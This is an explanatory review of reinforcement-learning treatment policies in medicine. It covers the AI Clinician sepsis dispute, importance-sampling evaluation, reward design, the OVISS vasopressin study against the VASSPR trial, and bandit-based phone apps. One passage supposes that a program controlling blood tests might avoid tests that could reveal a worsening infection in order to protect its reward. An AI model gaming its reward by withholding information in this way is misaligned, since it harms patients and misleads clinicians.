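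Gottesman and colleagues also give a rule for converting a value into a death rate. If a share m of patients dies after T steps, the value is about γᵀ × (100 − 200m). If stays at the other hospitals lasted about 14 steps, as they did in Boston, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of 17 per cent, close to the 16.4 per cent who died in hospital. The AI Clinician's value of 84.5 corresponds to 1.4 per cent. A policy that changes only fluids and vasopressors is very unlikely to prevent more than nine in ten deaths, especially as Komorowski and colleagues themselves note that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years, so the estimate probably reflects the weaknesses of the method more than the quality of the policy.

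### The dispute over giving no drugs

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found the same warning sign in the AI Clinician's published results. In most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors. They argued that importance sampling had skewed the comparison, because the doctors' score included patients who died despite good care, while the program's score could exclude such patients if it recommended a different treatment.

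They also built their own version, with one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. About 40 per cent of them died. The best learned policy had an estimated value of 40, which corresponds to a death rate of about 30 per cent. Yet it recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period.

Komorowski, Celi and three co-authors replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agree that the no-drug policy's score is misleading, because weighted importance sampling evaluates that policy only on the healthiest patients, who needed no drugs. But they argue that the same bias doesn't explain their own result, because it would have led the program to recommend no drugs for most patients, and the program instead recommended more vasopressors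 than the doctors gave.

This answers the specific criticism that the program had learned to do nothing. The estimate of 84.5 is still in doubt, because the program was graded mainly on patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations, and those patients may have differed from the rest in other ways. The reply concedes that "little inference can be drawn" where the program's policy differs from the doctors', which is where a new policy might save or lose lives.

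The authors also argue that the program does not recommend untested treatments, because doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states. This offers some protection at a single step, but it leaves few complete matching sequences to learn from. With a 5 per cent match at each step, only one patient in 8,000 would match for three steps in a row.

In another check, they used their table of moves to simulate 2.5 million patients receiving the doctors' treatment. The predicted death rate was 22.47 per cent, against 22.5 per cent in the data. This shows that the table reproduces what had already happened, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen under a different policy.

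They object more strongly to the re-implementation. Jeter and colleagues used a different model and a small part of the data, and left out patients who had not received both treatments, even though deciding whether to start a drug is one of the hardest choices in intensive care. A single patient also can't show how a policy behaves in general. This patient's doctors tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little increase in the dose, which suggests they had a reason that isn't in the records.

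### Why mortality was lowest where doctors agreed

Researchers found that patients did best when their doses matched the program's, and this comparison seems to avoid importance sampling. To make it, they plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the program recommended. If the program's policy is good, the curve should be U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the difference is zero.

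Gottesman and colleagues plotted this curve for their learned policy and got the expected U shape. They also got U-shaped curves for random doses and for no treatment. For vasopressors, they couldn't tell the three policies apart.

For a policy of no treatment, the gap is just the dose the patient received. Mortality rises with the gap because doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who die more often. Other policies produce much the same curve unless they recommend the top dose level. Researchers group doses into levels, and because most patients receive small amounts and a few receive very large ones, three of the four non-zero levels are close to zero.

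In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues point out another weakness of their original graph. It averaged the gap between the recommended and given doses over each patient's stay, so someone who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. Their new graphs add up the gaps regardless of direction, so opposite errors no longer cancel out. But sicker patients still receive larger doses, so the new graphs can't separate the effect of the dose from the severity of the illness either.

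The same association can distort what a program learns. Gottesman and colleagues found that their policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the most severe organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The program had almost no examples of minimal treatment to compare with these deaths, so it rated minimal treatment higher. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found the same bias. They changed the learning method to reduce it, marked treatments that were rare in the data, and had the program offer several options with a level of confidence instead of a single dose.

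### Video-game networks and design choices

Several teams replaced the table of 750 states with a deep Q-network, a method that became known for playing Atari games. The network takes in a patient's measurements and estimates Q(s,a), the value of each of the 25 dose combinations. For each recorded step, training moves the estimate for the dose the patient received towards

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

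which is the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Later versions, also from work on games, use a second network to limit overestimation and calculate the value of the patient's condition separately from the added value of the treatment.

The games provided the algorithm but not the means of checking it. As Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, point out, researchers can evaluate an Atari policy by letting it play. Since nobody could safely do that with sepsis patients, Lu and colleagues asked whether the method at least gave consistent advice. They trained it on the records of 7,956 patients and varied five choices:

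- whether the state included the doses a patient had already received
- whether each step lasted one hour or four
- whether the reward reflected short-term risk or long-term survival
- which of two standard networks summarised the patient's history
- which random numbers set the network's starting parameters.

The recommendations were sensitive to all five. Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. Ignoring earlier doses means assuming that they matter only through the patient's current measurements, which is probably false for drugs with lasting side effects. Step length also matters. Jeter and colleagues explain that a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover after treatment within one four-hour step, so the summary of that step may show a vasopressor given at normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and call it an initial compromise with the available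 data. The random starting parameters, however, have no medical meaning, so a doctor would have no reason to prefer one resulting policy to another.

Simple clustering has the same problem. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times from different random starting points. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the first only 26 per cent of the time. With 200 groups, agreement with the original policy fell to 14 per cent.

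More recent work shows that the way researchers describe the doses can matter just as much. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing*, trained programs to set norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, and to decide whether to add a second, vasopressin. Some could choose any norepinephrine dose within a range, some chose from fixed blocks, and others moved the current dose up or down. One version also had a memory of earlier steps, trained with a technique from Atari research. The reward was based on survival, with a small penalty for using the drugs. The share of decisions in which each program recommended vasopressin was:

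| How the program set norepinephrine | Vasopressin recommended |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 38.8% |
| Did not set it | 79.8% |
| Any dose in the range | 77.8% |
| 3 blocks | 76.8% |
| 5 blocks | 96.3% |
| 10 blocks | 92.3% |
| Changes of up to 0.1 | 12.4% |
| Changes of up to 0.2 | 97.3% |
| 10 blocks, with memory | 100.0% |

When the program was allowed to change norepinephrine by up to 0.2 micrograms per kg per minute instead of 0.1, it went from rarely recommending vasopressin to almost always recommending it. This is a very large change in medical advice, even though the two versions of the program also differed slightly in how strongly training penalised unusual doses.

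With a more detailed reward, Zou and colleagues report that programs choosing from five or ten blocks had an estimated gain over the doctors more than three times that of the continuous version. The estimated reward rose by much less, from 112 for the doctors to 155 for the best program, or 39 per cent. The estimate also depends on a change to importance sampling. For the main results, the researchers averaged the ratios from each step instead of multiplying them. If a doctor matches the policy at nine steps out of ten, with a ratio of 3.3 each time, and departs from it completely at the tenth, the product is zero but the average is about 3. Averaging makes the estimate far more stable, but it then includes the outcomes of patients who received a different sequence of treatments from the policy's. The researchers report that multiplying the ratios gave improvements in a similar range to those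 in OVISS, an earlier study of when to start vasopressin.

### Rewards based on survival

A reward for survival measures what patients care about most, but the program receives it only once, after as many as 18 decisions in the AI Clinician's case. If a patient dies, the reward doesn't directly show which dose was wrong. Jeter and colleagues argue that the AI Clinician failed to learn the basic connection between low blood pressure and the need for treatment because its reward left out short-term goals.

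Komorowski and colleagues deliberately chose 90-day survival as the reward. In their reply, they cite randomised trials in which improving a short-term measure, such as urine output or oxygen levels, was followed by worse survival. Trials of different blood-pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in mortality. A program rewarded for normal blood pressure might harm the patient's organs by giving large amounts of fluid to reach it.

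*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to give earlier feedback without changing which policy is best. Designers choose a function Φ that estimates the patient's condition and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. Suppose Φ is the estimated chance of survival in points, γ is 1 and Φ is zero once the stay has ended. A patient's estimate rises from 60 to 75 after the first dose, then falls to 70, and the stay ends. The additions are +15, −5 and −70, which sum to −60. The total is always minus the starting estimate, whatever the treatment, so it can't favour one policy over another. The program still learns early that the first dose was followed by an improvement.

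The sepsis projects that Riachi and colleagues examined did not follow this rule. One penalised high or rising organ-failure scores, and its policy recommended less treatment for patients with severe sepsis. Another approach, which Lu and colleagues used as their baseline, rewards a fall in the log-odds of death predicted by a separate network. If the predicted risk falls from 40 to 25 per cent, the reward is 0.69. When γ is 1, the sum of these rewards depends only on the first and last predictions. The program therefore learns to lower the predicted risk, and patients' actual survival affects the rewards only through the data used to train the predictor.

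Riachi and colleagues also warn that a program given control of blood tests as well as drugs might avoid tests that could reveal a worsening infection, because a bad result would lower its reward.

Researchers have recently looked for rewards that carry more information than survival alone. *TECM* (2025), a study of the blood thinner heparin in surgical sepsis, argues that rewarding only the final result is not enough in medicine. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, base their reward on doctors' discharge summaries. A language model read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1, for a rapid and possibly avoidable death, to 5, for a good recovery. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries as a check.

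The researchers then trained a network to assign a reward to every step so that patients with higher scores received higher totals. If two patients' totals are R₁ and R₂, the model puts the chance that the first had the better course at

exp(R₁) / [ exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) ]

For totals of 2 and 1, this probability is 73 per cent. Training raises the probability of the order given by the summaries, and gives more weight to pairs with very different scores and to summaries that discuss sepsis in detail. This turns one judgement about a whole stay into feedback on each four-hour step.

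Tan and colleagues used records of 25,370 intensive-care stays and applied the same learning algorithm to each reward they compared. Policies trained on the new reward were associated with more days without organ support and faster recovery from shock, while mortality was similar to that under rewards based on outcomes. The pattern held on data from outside the original hospital. The new reward can distinguish a survivor who recovers fully from one with lasting complications, whereas a reward that gives every survivor +100 cannot. However, it also reflects the opinions of the doctors who wrote the summaries, who already knew how the patient had fared. The evidence again comes entirely from past records.

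Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends that researchers use changes to the reward as a main test of a policy. If a small change produces very different advice, Zhao thinks the researchers have found a problem with the reward rather than a best policy. Zhao also advises against using a large negative reward to rule out a dangerous treatment, because a program may still select the treatment if the expected gain outweighs the penalty. A fixed prohibition on the treatment avoids this.

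### From records to patients

A prediction is much easier to check against records than a policy. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, describes an early model that used the first day's data from 3,014 patients to predict how much fluid they would need on the second. It was right 77.8 per cent of the time, which the researchers could check because the records included the second day. The records don't show whether a patient who received one dose would have done better on another.

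Reports of clinical RL don't always distinguish estimates made from patient records from results in patients treated with the system. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews 46 studies, selected from 1,594 articles published between 2014 and 2024. Most are in critical care and endocrinology, mainly diabetes. The review groups the studies by category, algorithm, year and specialty, but doesn't count how many of the systems were used on patients. It reports a 97.81 per cent survival rate on MIMIC-III for one sepsis program, and says that another, based on 23,106 admissions, significantly reduced deaths by changing the dose and timing of steroids. Both results are estimates from the records of patients whom clinicians had treated without these programs. The review's clearest example of a system acting on real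 patients is PowerED, which divided counsellors' time among people at risk of misusing opioids and did not choose drug doses.

Zhao's review of work up to 2025 describes the field as "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence". Zhao could not combine the results of prospective evaluations because there were too few and their outcomes varied too much. Komorowski and colleagues had asked for a prospective evaluation. In a 2019 reply, they called the AI Clinician a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and said it may have learned some wrong decisions.

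A trial would also have to account for the doctors, who can accept, change or ignore a recommendation. Zhao regards the doctor and the program together as the policy that needs testing. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment on how doctors respond to recommendations, using 24 patient scenarios and doses from the AI Clinician. In some scenarios, the program's doses agreed with those of the original doctors for both treatments, and in others only for the fluid or only for the vasopressor. A flawed program is less dangerous if doctors usually reject its bad advice, but a doctor who trusts it too readily may give a dose that neither the evidence nor their own judgement supports.

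Zhao suggests starting with a silent trial, in which the program receives live data but the staff don't see its recommendations. This could reveal missing measurements, delayed laboratory results and doses that no doctor would accept. The AI Clinician, for example, learned from some laboratory values that doctors would not yet have had when they made their decisions. But patients in a silent trial still receive usual treatment, so researchers would need a controlled trial in which doctors see the recommendations to find out whether the program saves lives.

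## When to start vasopressin: one policy tested on records from 227 hospitals

The AI Clinician chose among 25 combinations of doses, but a later policy decides only whether a patient already receiving norepinephrine should start vasopressin now. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained this policy on records from five Californian hospitals and applied it, unchanged, to records from 227 others. The study, known as OVISS, therefore tests whether a policy learned in one place still looks good elsewhere.

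Vasopressin is a hormone that narrows blood vessels through a different mechanism from norepinephrine, and patients with septic shock often have too little of it. International guidelines suggest adding it when norepinephrine doesn't raise blood pressure enough, but they don't specify the norepinephrine dose at which to add it, and practice varies widely.

### One decision an hour

The team divided each patient's stay into hours, up to 120. The records gave 14 measurements for each hour, including blood pressure, the norepinephrine dose, lactate (which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) and the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. Each hour, the policy either started vasopressin or waited. It didn't set the dose or decide when to stop the drug.

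The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal written for intensive-care doctors, lists the points in the reward:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The patient survives the hour | +1 |
| The SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure returns to 65 mmHg or more over the next four hours | +1 |
| The norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |
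| The patient dies | −20 |

The policy was trained on data from 3,608 patients with fitted Q-iteration, which estimates the value of starting vasopressin and of waiting, much as deep Q-networks did for sepsis doses. The Bottom Line notes that the training did not penalise actions doctors had never taken in a given situation, so the policy could overrate them, a common problem in offline RL.

### The policy at other hospitals

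The external records covered 10,217 patients. Doctors had started vasopressin in 31 per cent of them, and the policy would have started it in 87 per cent. Its median start came four hours after the onset of shock, compared with five for the doctors, and at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kg per minute, compared with 0.37. Patients were also less ill at that point, with a median SOFA score of 7 instead of 9. The three sets of records differed a good deal:

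| Records | Hospitals | Patients | Doctors: share started, median norepinephrine dose | Policy: share started, median norepinephrine dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (Boston) | 1 | 3,056 | 48%, 0.28 | 87%, 0.16 |
| eICU (across the US) | 208 | 910 | 20%, 0.68 | 89%, 0.35 |
| UPMC (Pennsylvania) | 18 | 6,251 | 24%, 0.60 | 87%, 0.20 |

The test was narrower than the figure of 227 hospitals suggests. Nineteen of the hospitals supplied 91 per cent of the patients, and the 208 eICU hospitals supplied fewer than five patients each on average.

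Practice in Pennsylvania differed greatly from that at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), whose hospitals supplied the training data. UCSF's doctors typically added vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.14, less than a quarter of the dose in Pennsylvania. At the onset of shock, 57 per cent of patients in Pennsylvania were on a ventilator, compared with 19 per cent at UCSF. In Pennsylvania, the policy recommended adding vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20, much closer to UCSF's practice than to local practice, so it may partly have learned UCSF's practice. That can't explain how often it recommends the drug, because UCSF's doctors gave vasopressin to only 25 per cent of their patients.

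The policy's expected reward, estimated by importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' in the validation records, with a 95 per cent interval from 15 to 52. For the 628 UCSF patients kept out of training, the estimated gain was 15 points, but the interval ran from −48 to 129.

The team also looked directly at deaths, estimating how the odds of dying in hospital related to whether the doctor's decision each hour matched the policy's recommendation. The odds ratio for agreement was 0.81 (interval 0.73 to 0.91). As a rough guide, a patient with a 40 per cent chance of dying has odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 0.81 gives odds of 0.54, which is a chance of about 35 per cent.

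For 2,362 patients, the policy recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it at some point. Doctors started it in the hour the policy recommended for only 14 per cent of these patients.

### How confounding could produce the result

Confounding occurs when something affects both the treatment and the outcome, so that the treatment appears to cause a difference it didn't. Suppose 1,000 patients receive vasopressin and the timing makes no difference to anyone. Half are moderately ill, and 20 per cent of them die, while the other half are severely ill, and 60 per cent die. The severely ill mostly get the drug late, because their doctors add it only after norepinephrine has failed.

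| Patients | Early start | Deaths | Late start | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Severely ill | 100 | 60 (60%) | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| All | 500 | 140 (28%) | 500 | 260 (52%) |

Early treatment seems to cut mortality almost in half, even though it has no effect. If doctors instead rush the drug to patients who are collapsing, early treatment will look harmful.

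Kalimouttou and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was less likely. In the example, a severely ill patient had a one in five chance of an early start, so each of the 100 who got one counts as five people. Each moderately ill patient with an early start counts as 1.25. The early group then represents 500 moderately ill and 500 severely ill patients, of whom 40 per cent die. The same calculation gives 40 per cent for the late group, so the false benefit disappears.

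The correction works only if the records show who is severely ill. The OVISS data left out the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, also list antibiotics and bacterial culture results as missing. External validation doesn't solve this problem, because if doctors in Boston and Pittsburgh also delay vasopressin in patients whose infections are out of control, the same false benefit will appear in both places.

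### What the study's checks can rule out

The *E-value* measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result completely. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

When deaths are common, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about √0.81, or 0.9. Putting its inverse, 1.11, into the formula gives 1.46, the figure that Kalimouttou and colleagues report. To explain away the whole association, a hidden factor would need a risk ratio of at least 1.46 with both agreement and death, beyond the effects of the factors the study measured. For 0.91, the end of the confidence interval closer to no effect, the formula gives only 1.27.

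This rules out a trivial confounder, but staff vigilance remains a plausible one. Attentive staff might start vasopressin early and also find the source of the infection sooner, a possible explanation that the researchers mention. When they added hospital and intensive-care unit features to the Pennsylvanian analysis, the odds ratio was 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01).

The team then ran two falsification tests, comparisons in which a sound method should find nothing. One checked whether agreement with the policy predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. It didn't, with an odds ratio of 1.17 and an interval from 0.94 to 1.44. This is some evidence against a statistical fault that creates spurious associations, but the test can't detect the confounding in the example, because severe illness kills patients in both odd and even hours.

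In the other test, the team replaced the policy with a rule to start vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock. The odds ratio was 1.10, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.30, so the method doesn't make every early rule look beneficial. But the rule is an odd choice for this test because nobody knows whether starting at two hours has an effect. If starting at around four hours saves lives, starting at two might also save some.

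The results were similar when the analysis was limited to patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and whose doctors gave it. Differences between patients who received the drug and those who never did can't explain this result, but the reasons some patients received it sooner still could. The association disappeared among patients whose doctors had started the drug within 12 hours.

Changes to the design affected the results more. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. The results were no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. The medical justification for the original settings is not strong enough to make them the only reasonable choices.

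Agreement with the policy also looked better than agreement with three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine passes 0.7. Murray and colleagues object that these rules start the drug too late for a fair comparison and suggest a norepinephrine threshold of 0.25 instead. Without that comparison, it isn't clear whether the policy has learned which patients need vasopressin or only that doctors should start it sooner.

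### A reward that favours a second drug

Vasopressin raises blood pressure, so doctors can reduce norepinephrine after starting it. The reward gives a point for that reduction whether or not the patient is recovering.

The reward can count the same reduction in norepinephrine again through the SOFA score. In the original SOFA table, a norepinephrine dose above 0.1 scores four points and a smaller dose scores three, while vasopressin scores nothing. Suppose a patient's norepinephrine dose falls from 0.12 to 0.09 three hours after vasopressin starts, and nothing else changes. If the reward compares each hour with the hours that follow, each of the three hours before the fall earns one point for the lower dose and three for the lower SOFA score. Replacing some norepinephrine with vasopressin then earns 12 points, more than half the penalty for a death.

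The Bottom Line criticises this double counting and questions the balance between survival and time. Before discounting, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours earns 24 points for survival. A patient who dies there after 44 hours earns 44 points and loses 20, for the same total.

The reward has no penalty for side effects either, although vasopressin can reduce blood flow to the fingers and the gut. The reward therefore favoured starting the drug over waiting, which may be why the policy recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of patients.

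This bias can't by itself explain the odds ratio of 0.81, because that analysis counted deaths, not reward points. But it weakens the importance-sampling result, which measures success by the same reward. Murray and colleagues suggest retraining the policy with a reward in which small improvements can never add up to more than the penalty for death.

### Different answers from the same records

Other researchers have studied the timing of vasopressin without RL. Some use *target trial emulation*, in which they describe the randomised trial they would like to run, including who could enter, when follow-up would start and which treatments they would compare. They then select and analyse past records to imitate that trial.

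*Timing of Vasopressin Initiation and In-Hospital Mortality in Norepinephrine-Defined Shock* (2026) uses MIMIC-IV and eICU to compare patients who started vasopressin within six hours of norepinephrine with those who started between six and 24 hours. Patients had to survive the first six hours to be in the late group, which would make late treatment look better than it is, so the study follows both groups from the six-hour mark. After weighting for differences in the early measurements, the odds ratio for death with an early start was 0.69 in MIMIC-IV and 0.81 in eICU.

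These results seem to support OVISS, but they come from two of the databases that OVISS already used, so they add little independent evidence. The emulation also includes only patients who received vasopressin within 24 hours. In a real trial, the late group would also include people who recovered on norepinephrine alone. Without them, the late group is mostly patients who got worse after the sixth hour.

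A study by Sacha and colleagues used the same two databases and reached a different conclusion. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) reports that among 1,409 patients, the time from shock to vasopressin was not significantly associated with death after adjusting for norepinephrine dose and lactate at the start of vasopressin. Patients who started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 28 micrograms a minute had nearly double the odds of death of those who started at 9. But adjusting for the dose could hide a real benefit of early treatment, because if a patient deteriorates while waiting, the higher dose reflects part of the harm caused by the delay.

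The link between following a rule and surviving also appears with a rule other than OVISS. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25. Mortality was 30.6 per cent when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6 per cent when they didn't. In the small group who received vasopressin before the threshold, 47.4 per cent developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, compared with 13.2 per cent of those whose doctors withheld it beyond the threshold.

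### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so researchers don't have to guess which confounders are missing. Two earlier trials, VASST and VANISH, compared vasopressin with norepinephrine. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that both confirmed that patients on vasopressin need less norepinephrine, an outcome OVISS rewards, but neither found fewer deaths overall. VANISH also found no significant difference in days free from kidney failure, according to 2 Minute Medicine. In OVISS, however, patients whose treatment matched the policy had less than half the odds of needing a kidney machine, a difference so large that confounding probably explains part of it.

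VASST, a trial of 778 patients, gives some support for starting vasopressin earlier. Among patients who needed less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute, 26.5 per cent of the vasopressin group died within 28 days, against 35.7 per cent of the comparison group. For someone who weighs 75 kg, that limit is 0.20 micrograms per kg a minute, which is the median norepinephrine dose at which the policy starts vasopressin. However, the evidence that vasopressin worked better in this subgroup than in sicker patients was weak. The trial also started the drug late, on average 11.9 hours after patients qualified, according to NEJM Clinician.

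Murray and colleagues considered the apparent benefit in OVISS larger than expected, because the relative risk of death with vasopressin and similar drugs was 0.95 in the pooled trials, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said that OVISS "does not tell us that reinforcement learning is better" than clinicians at these decisions, but she took it as evidence that starting vasopressin earlier improves outcomes.

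A large trial has since tested that idea. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, VASSPR, which ran in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternated monthly between an instruction to add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 and an instruction to wait until it reached 0.4. The trial randomized which instruction each hospital used first. Doctors could depart from the instruction for any patient, but the analysis grouped patients by the instruction in force when they entered the trial.

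The results appeared in October 2026. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reports that among 3,959 adults, neither 28-day survival nor other measures of recovery differed significantly between the two instructions. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the early start. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse.

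The trial could plausibly have detected an effect as large as the one in OVISS. Peltan's team had assumed that 33 per cent of patients would die under the later threshold, and the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 would lower that to about 28.5 per cent. The team had planned to detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points with 2,050 patients but enrolled almost twice as many. However, they expected about 30 per cent of patients never to reach even the lower threshold, and these patients would dilute any benefit.

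VASSPR didn't test the OVISS policy, which considers lactate, organ failure and time as well as the norepinephrine dose. Some patients may benefit from starting vasopressin early and others from waiting, and the policy may be able to separate the two groups even though a fixed threshold can't. But the trial contradicts the simplest interpretation of OVISS, that doctors would save lives by starting vasopressin earlier in most patients. Three sets of records from 227 hospitals had appeared to support that interpretation.

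As of late 2026, no trial appears to have reported results for patients treated with the OVISS policy. The Cleveland Clinic has registered a pilot in which software in the electronic health record assigns an estimated 300 patients to early or standard vasopressin. According to FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, the main aim is to show that the software can get the two groups to start the drug at different norepinephrine doses. Researchers could use a similar system to deliver the OVISS policy's hourly advice. They would need to compare the policy with both usual care and a fixed early threshold to learn whether timing the drug for each patient adds any benefit.

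## Phone messages that learn from patients' responses

A hospital can safely test two reminders by sending one at random, but a doctor can't test vasopressin that way. If the message doesn't work, the patient ignores it and gets another the next day. Because a mistake does so little harm, researchers can let an RL program try actions on real patients and learn from the results. The program also records the probability of each choice it makes, so researchers don't have to guess why patients were treated differently, as they do with sepsis records.

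Most of these programs are *bandit algorithms*, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with a limited number of coins has to divide them between trying unfamiliar machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. A bandit algorithm makes the same trade-off between actions. It is a simple form of RL because it chooses each action for its immediate reward and ignores any effect on later situations.

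### How Thompson sampling chooses a message

In *Thompson sampling*, a common bandit method, the program keeps a range of plausible payoffs for each message. It draws one value at random from each range, sends the message with the highest draw, and uses the patient's response to update that message's range.

Suppose a program can send a woman with diabetes either a plain reminder or feedback on how many days she took her pills last week. The payoff is 1 if she takes all her pills that day and 0 if she doesn't. At the start, the program treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After 25 days, it has these estimates:

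| Message | Days sent | Days she took all her pills | Estimated success rate | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 20 | 14 | 68% | 48–85% |
| Feedback | 5 | 3 | 57% | 22–88% |

A program that always sent the message with the best estimate might never try feedback again, even though five days is too short a test. Thompson sampling might draw 66 per cent for the reminder and 74 per cent for feedback, and so send feedback. With these ranges, feedback gets the higher draw about 30 per cent of the time. After feedback is sent, that chance rises to 40 per cent if the woman takes her pills and falls to 18 per cent if she doesn't. As the ranges narrow, the program sends the worse message less often.

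A *contextual* bandit also bases its choice on the situation, such as the time of day. Learning about every situation separately would take too much data, so the program usually predicts the reward with a formula and keeps a plausible range for each number in the formula.

### Why the models are simple

In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) list chess and video games among RL's successes, then explain why HeartSteps, their phone app for people with mildly raised blood pressure, needs a different design. Five times a day, the app decides whether to suggest a walk. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps the user takes in the next 30 minutes.

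A 90-day trial gives at most 450 decisions per person, and people may lose interest long before a program that needs many attempts has learned anything. The responses are also noisy, because a wrist tracker can count hand movements as steps and the app has no data on most of the things that affect whether someone walks. A deep network has far too many parameters to learn from so little data. HeartSteps uses a linear formula in which the benefit of a suggestion depends on only four things: recent suggestions, use of the app, location, and how much the person's step count at that time of day has varied over the past week. The program starts with estimates from an earlier study, in which 37 people received suggestions at random for six weeks.

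Planning far ahead would make the noise worse, but a program that considers only the next half hour would send too many messages, since people get tired of them. In the earlier study, suggestions had less effect the longer people took part. Liao and colleagues therefore added a *dosage*, X, which measures how many suggestions a person has received recently:

X(next) = 0.95 · X(now) + 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision, or 0.95 · X(now) if it hasn't

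Someone who starts with a dosage of zero and gets five suggestions in a day reaches 4.5. After a day without suggestions, the dosage falls to 3.5. The program uses a small MDP, in which its actions affect only the dosage, to estimate how much a suggestion will reduce future walking by raising the dosage. It then calculates the probability that the immediate benefit exceeds this reduction. If the estimated benefit is 0.10 on the reward's scale, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the probability is 84 per cent when there is no future reduction and 69 per cent when the reduction is 0.05.

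The program sends a suggestion with that probability, kept between 10 and 80 per cent. These limits make it keep exploring in case the person changes. They also protect the statistical analysis after the trial, because without them importance sampling would give very large weights to very unlikely choices.

The dosage only partly solved the problem of tiring people. According to the trial's protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the program was meant to send fewer suggestions when responses dropped and so "give the individual a break". But in a pilot with eight participants, it still sent suggestions, with a probability of 20 to 40 per cent, to one person who didn't respond to them. When another participant began to respond less, the program took about six days to start cutting back.

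### Real learning or chance

Seven of the eight pilot participants walked more than in their first week, when they wore a tracker but received no suggestions. On average, the eight took 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision. This is weak evidence for the algorithm, because there was no control group and any new app might have encouraged people to walk.

Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, examined the full trial, which had 91 users and also lacked a separate control group. Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 showed a striking pattern in the program's estimates. The program had apparently learned that suggestions helped 17 of them in almost every situation and the other in almost none. The researchers simulated the trial 500 times with suggestions that had no effect. About 20 per cent of the simulations produced at least 18 such patterns, so the original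 18 could easily be due to chance.

Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, passed a similar test in some situations. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. For 70 days, the program decided before each morning and evening brushing whether to send a prompt, or 140 times per person. Toothbrushes with sensors measured how well the patients brushed.

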